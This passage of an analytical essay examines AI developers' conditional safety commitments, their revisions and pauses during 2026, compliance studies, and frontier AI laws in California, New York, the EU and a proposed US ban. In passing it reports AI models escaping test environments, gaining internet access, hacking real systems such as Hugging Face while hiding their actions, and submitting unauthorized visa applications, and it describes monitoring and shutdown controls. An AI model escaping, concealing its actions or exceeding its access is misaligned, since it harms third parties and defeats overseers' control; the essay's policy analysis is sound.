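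Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but few people are persuaded when it is unclear whether a threshold has been crossed.

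Some of the later safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made its higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

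Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had never thought the promises needed to be unbreakable. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one original goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that commitments could do this if falling short would be embarrassing. By this standard the old policy had some success. Anthropic says it built better filters against weapons advice to comply with level 3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But Karnofsky and Anthropic also argued that the threat of a pause had discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold.

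The argument about rivals is the strongest of these, because a lone pause can fail in the way Anthropic describes. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The 2024 escape clause already covered the case where a rival went first, and its only justification was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, and competition doesn't explain why a company that might be in the lead needed that freedom.

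### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. The post quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who in 2023 rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy set out when the company would pause, and called the conditions "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

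Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, thought Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If he is right, the company benefited from a promise and withdrew it before it had to give anything up for it, which is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

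Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He wrote that many employees, and much of the 2023 text, had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". But he thought it had been right to test such rules as voluntary policies first, because setting precise thresholds years in advance turned out to be extremely hard and a bad law would have been harder to undo.

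A company can be accused of breaking a conditional commitment or of withdrawing it. It breaks the commitment if the trigger occurs while the commitment is in force and the company doesn't respond. There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke its promise to pause in this way. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had determined that any model needed safeguards the company couldn't provide.

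Contract law wouldn't necessarily excuse that. In *Hochster v De la Tour*, an English case from 1853, an employer hired a courier for a journey starting in June and cancelled in May. The court let the courier sue without waiting for June. But Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and courts generally won't enforce a promise that its maker can withdraw at will. If the policy was that kind of promise, Anthropic had no binding obligation to break, but "commitment" was the wrong word for it.

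I think Anthropic kept to the letter of its policy but broke an expectation that its own staff had encouraged. Even most critics don't think it should have paused just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should still be held accountable. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for announcing the change instead of waiting until the old rule would have blocked a launch.

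Williams and Freund, writing for the research institute GovAI, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and say so. They preferred the last option because the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They had never thought a pause was likely. But they also thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

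They also noted that if Anthropic stopped work, everyone would understand that it thought the danger was serious. Far fewer people would react if it instead published a long report concluding that the risk was too high and released the model anyway. Chris Painter of METR similarly worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

### Changes made shortly before a rule applied

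Version 3.0 wasn't the only revision to arrive just as a rule was about to matter.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | What was about to happen, or had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests by the time it developed models at the current level | It activated level 3 safeguards less than eight weeks later |
| 14 May 2025 | Stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | It released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 eight days later |
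| 24 February 2026 | Removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher | Two weeks earlier, it had said that this threshold was becoming hard to rule out |
| 8 July 2026 | Clarified that steady or slowing progress wouldn't cross the AI research threshold | It took stock of its models for the August Risk Report a week later |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For example, it argued that the weapons danger at level 3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through an employee stealing the weights. The timing is also partly innocent, because people examine a rule most closely, and find its faults, when they are about to apply it. But a company avoiding its own rules would produce the same pattern, and Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

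Not every revision loosened the policy. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. That month it also said in the policy that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so, a statement of intent that doesn't specify what would trigger a pause.

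In May 2026, Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had been whether a model could significantly help a capable team. It is now whether a model could substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists that such a team would otherwise have to recruit. This is more precise but probably harder for a model to meet. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to show the full Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now see it, and the rest get a lightly redacted version. This protects secrets, but it also means fewer employees can raise objections based on the full report.

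Anthropic has done reasonably well at the softer goals it set in version 3.0. It launched its ambitious security research projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met another goal on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks and comparing it with the results of offering outsiders rewards for finding them. In February it had been only moderately confident of meeting this goal. These results support Karnofsky's view that a public goal can motivate a company without binding it. But Anthropic already wanted to reach these goals and graded itself, so its success is weak evidence of how it would treat a rule requiring it to stop.

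### The Seoul deadline and the other escape clauses

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the deadline. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among the signatories that missed it. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026, fewer than the 16 that first signed.

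xAI published a draft on the first day of the summit. The draft applied only to future models, and xAI said it would revise it within three months. It published the final version in August 2025, more than three months late and after releasing its Grok 4 model.

Several frameworks let the company adjust to its rivals:

| Policy | When the company may relax its safeguards | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
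| Anthropic, 2023 | In an extreme emergency | Consult the authorities and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
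| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar standards | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully drafted, because it limits how far the company can relax its safeguards. But OpenAI only has to be more protective than its least careful competitor, so the limit may not protect people very much. Google DeepMind's wording is so broad that it is hard to imagine what would break it, since there will probably always be a developer somewhere with lower standards.

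### Alleged breaches

The most direct accusation that a company ignored its own trigger concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the level below "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework required any such model to have safeguards against its own misbehavior, such as deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. The group said this also broke a California law.

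OpenAI replied that it had followed its framework. It said those safeguards were necessary only for models that combined High cyber capability with the ability to act on their own over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the report published with the model.

Both readings may be defensible, so a breach hasn't been proven. But OpenAI both wrote and interpreted the rule, and it published its interpretation on the day it needed to rely on it. An outside body with the power to settle the rule's meaning in advance would have protected either the public or OpenAI's reputation, depending on whether the Midas Project was right.

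Other complaints are about promises to publish information. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Publishing a report late does less harm than leaving out a safeguard, but outsiders need the reports to check whether safeguards are in place.

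### What compliance studies measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, is one of the most systematic attempts to score companies on their promises. They divided eight promises from 2023 into 30 indicators and checked the public record of 16 companies against them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

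A zero here means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had protected its weights, so a secretive company with good security scores the same as one with no security. Most of these promises were also unconditional, so the scores don't show what a company does when a model crosses a threshold.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored 12 of the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have reached only 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks stated in numbers how much risk was acceptable or specified the capabilities at which the company would pause.

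That last gap limits any study of compliance, because a company can't break a promise to pause if its framework never defines when it must pause. A company with weak promises can therefore score well on compliance, and violations of strict promises are easier to detect. Anthropic could admit that it finished its tests three days late only because it had set an exact deadline.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

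On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on an unreleased model called Astra. Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI tightens controls its new model over cybersecurity risks AI*. A model at that level could attack well-defended computer systems on its own, without being told how. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

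On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity, until they met stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the tighter safeguards to the evidence about Astra and to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

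A commitment's trigger can only work if someone is monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes new monitoring that examines a model's internal activity at every token, which OpenAI made mandatory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. No such monitoring was running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

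The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed, so a fixed set of chips would do about 17 percent less work (1 − 1/1.2). Over a year, that is equivalent to stopping those chips for almost nine weeks, so the monitoring may eventually slow the affected training more than the two-week pause did.

OpenAI also adopted a new conditional commitment that is better designed than most. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), if staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or test. They therefore have to pause even without proof that the model is dangerous, although they still decide what counts as a false alarm.

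It is unclear whether a published trigger required the August pause. Fortune reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. The April 2025 version required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. But OpenAI never confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, saying only that it couldn't rule this out.

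OpenAI did more than it had promised if Astra was below the threshold, but if Astra was above it, pausing one kind of training for two weeks and putting some other work on hold fell short of a halt to development. OpenAI left open whether Astra had crossed the threshold, so it got credit for caution without having to halt development. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a capability threshold can change what a frontier developer does. OpenAI had named a threshold in advance, and when its tests suggested Astra might have crossed it, the company delayed valuable work before it was certain.

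OpenAI announced at the same time that it would rewrite the framework. Constantin reports that OpenAI thought the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited its systems. That may well be true, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, decided to revise its rules soon after they became burdensome.

### The pause in September and October

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This second pause was broader than the first but slightly shorter.

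The Preparedness Framework set thresholds for model capabilities, and gaining access to the internet wasn't one of them. OpenAI paused in response to an incident, and no published capability threshold required it to. While the pause was still in effect, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as other safety-critical industries do. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, and it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

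By November, OpenAI had moved its frontier training to environments with no live internet access and was having its strongest models continually test whether they could get out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

These are substantial changes, and OpenAI made them faster than a legislature could have. But OpenAI responded before the rule existed. If it had decided that the September incident was too minor to justify stopping, that decision would not have violated any published capability threshold.

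### Anthropic's delays after it dropped the promise

Anthropic has also held back models since it stopped promising to do so. Besides the release pause and the six-week pretraining delay of November 2026, it limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls, according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

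Version 3 of the policy may have contributed to the release pause, since Anthropic still promises to keep its filters against weapons advice at least as strong as before. Nothing in the published policy clearly required the delay to pretraining. In April, Mowshowitz had written that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period, and gave up something important to do so, that would prove the post's pessimism wrong. The November delays are some evidence against the most cynical view, that only profit would ever decide what the company did, though six weeks is hardly the extended pause Mowshowitz described.

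### Lines people would have drawn in 2020

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, argues that judging companies only by their written commitments is too lenient. He suggests imagining the commitments people would have written in 2020, which might have included a requirement that developers pause if an AI system appears to deceive people or pretends to share their goals. Dickens thinks AI has now crossed, or nearly crossed, every line on his list. He wants companies to act as if they had made these commitments and pause at least until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and the companies have put them in place.

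The argument is useful because people adjust to each new ability as it arrives. Behavior that would have alarmed almost everyone in 2020 can end up being reported as routine in a system card. People have a chance of noticing this if they ask what they would have said beforehand. Dickens also points out that a pause should not require proof of danger, since a red line is meant to make people act when a system looks potentially dangerous.

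The usual reply is that the old lines were badly chosen. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy required level 3 safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, the company downgraded this ability to a checkpoint for more testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for those safeguards. People writing a rule in 2020 knew even less about how AI would develop and would probably have made more mistakes.

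Even fairly good red lines would probably produce some false alarms. Suppose someone in 2020 had drawn five, and a harmless system had an independent 30 percent chance of crossing each. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 83 percent, so a single crossed line is weak evidence of danger. The chance of five false alarms would be only about 0.2 percent. But the lines aren't independent, because a more capable system would cross several at once, and Dickens chose his list after seeing what AI could do. Both facts weaken his case, though several crossed lines are still more worrying than one.

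The reply is convincing for a red line about passing an exam, because systems have passed many exams without doing serious harm. It is much weaker for red lines about deception and misbehavior. People feared those behaviors because a system that ignored its developer's wishes might one day act against other people. According to Johnson, models from several companies escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and in some cases hacked real systems. The old red line on misbehavior would have given a useful warning of this.

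Under Dickens's release condition, a pause lasts until safety researchers agree. They disagree about so much that it might never end, and companies know this. It would be better to treat each crossed line as a reason for a short halt and a public explanation. The developer would have to state what danger the line was meant to signal and what evidence now shows that it is absent, and someone outside the company would decide whether the explanation was good enough.

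If lines drawn six years ago were too crude to follow, the thresholds companies are writing now may look just as crude when a model reaches them. Companies can reasonably ask to correct their mistakes, but if they alone decide what was a mistake, they can excuse themselves from any line they cross.

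## Triggers written into law

A legislature can choose the trigger itself, for example by forbidding anyone to release a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon. It can also require each company to publish its own triggers and fine any company that ignores them. Companies can't weaken a trigger that lawmakers choose, but a badly drafted one may last for years. Letting companies choose means the people who know the models best can correct the trigger quickly, but it also lets companies weaken the trigger when it is about to cost them money.

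The main laws on frontier AI combine these approaches. Lawmakers set a compute threshold that determines which developers have duties, and those developers write their own capability thresholds. Williams and Freund point out that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for all three laws in this table.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
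| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the full duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Who writes the capability thresholds | The company, though the European Commission can challenge its judgment | The company | The company |
| Power to block a release | Yes, within the EU | No | Not in the statute |
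| Power to halt a training run | Not expressly | No | Not in the statute |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion a year trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company's safety framework forbids releasing a model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon until its filters reliably block such help. Tests show that the new model has this capability, and the filters will be three months late. The company wants to release the model now because it expects the model to bring in an extra $50 million over those three months.

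### California's SB 53

SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

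The company decides which capabilities would create such a risk and what safeguards they need. But once it has published its framework, breaking it also breaks the law. The company in the example therefore has to wait for its filters, unless it changes the framework first. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. The company could therefore loosen its rule, release the model the next day, and explain the new rule almost a month later.

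The company has to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases the model. Before that, it might not have to tell anyone. Crossing a capability threshold isn't an incident that developers must report. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, so it might not hear about the model until the filters were ready. An employee who works on these risks could go to the state attorney general sooner if the company was breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger, and SB 53 forbids the company from retaliating.

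If the company broke its framework, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is about four and a half hours of the company's revenue. One release might involve several violations, since misleading the public about compliance is a separate offense, but it would take 50 at the maximum penalty to cancel what the company expects to gain by releasing early. SB 53 gives no official the power to hold back the model, though the attorney general might be able to ask a court to do so under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

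Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as following a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and kept companies' assessments of internal models out of public view.

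Another of those changes limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Losing control of a model now counts only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, so an identical attack would not be reportable as a loss of control. It might still be reportable because, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted, the agents tried to hide what they were doing. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. A company's lawyers could dispute each condition.

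### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law has a similar history. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill would place broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

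New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, contained a statutory trigger that banned releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, amendments replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law and adopted that law's definition of which models to cover. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

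From January 2027, the company in the example would be in much the same position in New York as in California. It would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York, instead of 15 days in California, but crossing its own threshold would still not count as an incident.

The main difference is that New York will have a specialized regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes how the law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office will share enforcement with the state attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A regulator that can write rules might close some of the gaps, perhaps by asking for earlier notice when a model crosses a threshold. It could also have too few AI specialists to question what companies tell it.

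Congress could override both state laws by passing a federal one, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. By July 2026, Congress had not enacted a White House proposal to override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

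### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American figure, and by most estimates GPT-4 passed it in 2023. The Commission can change the threshold as technology changes, and it can designate a model trained with less compute if it is just as capable. In California, a state department recommends changes to the definition each year, but only the legislature can make them.

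Developers of these models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that gives companies a detailed way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that it complies.

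The Code gives companies less freedom than SB 53 does. Every signatory has to consider four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It also has to estimate when its models will reach higher tiers and leave a safety margin. It may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they aren't, it has to reduce them first, which may mean withholding the model or taking it off the market.

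Under the Code, the company in the example has to wait for its filters or find another way to make the risk acceptable. The Commission would already know about the model, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold. But it might not learn that the model had crossed the company's own capability threshold until it received the company's risk report, which is due by the release date. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

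Suppose the company decides that the risk is acceptable without the filters and releases the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test the model itself, order the company to reduce the risk, and restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which is $60 million here. The expected fine exceeds the $50 million gain from early release only if the company is nearly certain it will be fined the maximum. If it thinks the chance is even, the expected fine is $30 million. Withdrawal may be the better deterrent, since the company would also lose future European sales.

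The Commission has to decide to use these powers, and the model stays on sale until it does. EU finance ministers had similar discretion over budget deficits in 2003, and they chose not to penalize Germany and France. The Commission may also hesitate to withdraw a product that European companies depend on.

The Act has less power over unreleased models. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but its duty to reduce systemic risks includes risks from development. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether the Commission can intervene in a training run. The Commission has no express power to order a halt to one. A company could also forgo European sales and use the model only in the United States.

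Industry usually complains that the Act burdens too many developers and leaves too much to the Commission's judgment. The compute threshold supports the first complaint, because a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind. But any law that lets officials block dangerous models has to let someone decide which models are dangerous. Amodei's legislative principles would give the US government similar discretion.

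### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

SB 53 allows a company to be fined for breaking its own rules, which gives it a reason to write weaker ones. It was already easier to catch a company breaking an exact promise than a vague one, so the law may penalize a careful company that states exact thresholds but not one whose thresholds are vague.

Anthropic's conduct is some evidence for this. According to Williams and Freund, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, so its most ambitious promises and its legally enforceable ones are in different documents. A cautious lawyer would recommend this separation to any company, because it lets the company aim high in a voluntary policy while limiting the enforceable document to what it is sure it can do.

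The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Anthropic may have wanted a stable document for regulators while it experimented with its own policy. Having two documents also makes it harder to blame SB 53 for Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, since that promise was in the voluntary policy and the new fines applied to the document for regulators. In one respect, the law requires more than the policy, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, which Anthropic left out of version 3.0 of its policy less than two months after the law took effect.

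The law also partly covers voluntary policies. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that promised a safeguard in its voluntary policy and secretly left it out could therefore be liable. Honest mistakes and open changes to the policy aren't offenses.

Supporters of modest laws reply that a weak, enforced duty is worth more than a strong, unenforced one. Suppose a voluntary promise would remove 80 percent of a risk if the company kept it, but the company has only a 10 percent chance of doing so. On average, the promise removes 8 percent of the risk. A legal duty that would remove 20 percent of the risk, with a 90 percent chance of compliance, removes 18 percent on average. The promise is better only if the chance that the company keeps it is above 22.5 percent.

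This calculation assumes that the law changes what the company does. If the company would have taken three-quarters of the required measures anyway, the duty removes only another 4.5 percent of the risk, which wouldn't justify losing the strong promise. It would be best to have both, with the law as a minimum and the voluntary promise going beyond it. Anthropic's two documents could work like that, as long as the company doesn't come to treat the legal minimum as enough.

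Lawmakers can limit the side effect by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU's Code does with its four risks and measurable tiers. A company then can't avoid its duties by leaving out a difficult subject, though it can still refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025. Lawmakers could also require companies to publish any change to a threshold well before relying on it. In the example, a 90-day notice period would have made rewriting the rule pointless, because the filters would have been ready by then.

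### The White House Accord

The US federal government has no comparable law. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. In June 2026 Trump signed an order giving national security agencies early access to the AI models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies take part by choice and that the government can't use the review to block a launch.

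The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that it concerns AI in general, despite its name. Six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

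The Accord had no dates at first. In early December, the companies and a federal task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

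These are promises to do something by a date, whatever the models can do by then. They contain no trigger and no response to one. If an auditor found on 2 January that a model could help a novice make a weapon, there would be no agreed threshold to compare that finding with, and the deadlines would not require the company to hold the model back. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

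Trump said the companies had agreed to "self-police", according to the headline of Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration's allies have argued for this approach. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN.

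The Accord still has some value. Unlike a promise to be responsible, a commitment to hire an auditor by the end of December is something anyone can check. The Accord also includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code. If auditors gain access and experience, a later law could give them thresholds to apply. But companies can leave a voluntary agreement, and a president who dislikes it can drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

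The task force has also made one demand that works more like a trigger. In October it told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The demand applies as soon as rogue behavior appears, even if no one has been injured, so in that respect it is broader than SB 53. It would be much stronger with a definition of rogue behavior and a legal penalty for failing to report it.

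### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would put the triggers in statute and attach the most severe responses of any proposal here. They announced it on 3 September 2026, and it has not become law. Axios said it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes a bill that would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The bill's definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A company that tried to get around the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing the right to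 operate, and a person who did so could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill also lists "precursor" traits, which would make a system illegal even if it was far from superintelligent. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* reports that Sanders's office gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of the dangerous abilities the bill would outlaw. The sponsors' summary also lists conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. A new federal agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal.

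Precursor traits are useful triggers in principle because they should appear before the danger the ban is meant to prevent. They also take the decision away from the companies. In the earlier example, the company couldn't rewrite the threshold, and the agency wouldn't have to wait for a quarterly summary.

The triggers are hard to draft. A model needs the same skills for an unauthorized cyberattack that a security firm uses, with permission, to test a client's defenses. A trigger based on ability would therefore cover almost any model that is good at hacking. If the trigger is instead a tendency to attack without permission, the agency has to measure how a model will behave in situations that testers can't fully imitate. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face when the sponsors announced the bill, so under the second definition a model had met one of the triggers before Congress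 could vote.

The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. Current models outperform most people at many tasks, and "a broad range" sets no minimum number. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Supporters could answer that regulators usually clarify broad terms, but that is less reassuring when a misjudgment could send someone to prison. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

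Severe penalties may also discourage testing. A company that could lose the right to operate because its model had a precursor trait would have a strong reason not to look for one. The agency's own monitoring would reduce this problem only if its staff could find abilities that the developer hadn't found or had chosen not to report.

Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause all advanced AI development until the new agency was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. This release condition depends on the government's progress, not on whether any model is safe. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010 and issued its main mortgage rules about 18 months later. On that schedule, the pause would last about two and a half years. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving the agency without staff, or end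 it early with weak rules.

The bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, but the pause itself would bind only developers within reach of American law, so people who think the United States must stay ahead of China object to it. Those who believe the danger is close may accept a flawed definition because the alternative laws can't stop anything.

According to *Reason*, Casar in November described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would spare most existing products, but lawmakers would have to decide how much of the work AI must do before the ban applies. AI already writes much of the code at frontier developers, so a ban on any AI contribution would stop current research. A ban on only fully autonomous development would let a company continue by having one person approve whatever the AI proposed.

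## International red lines

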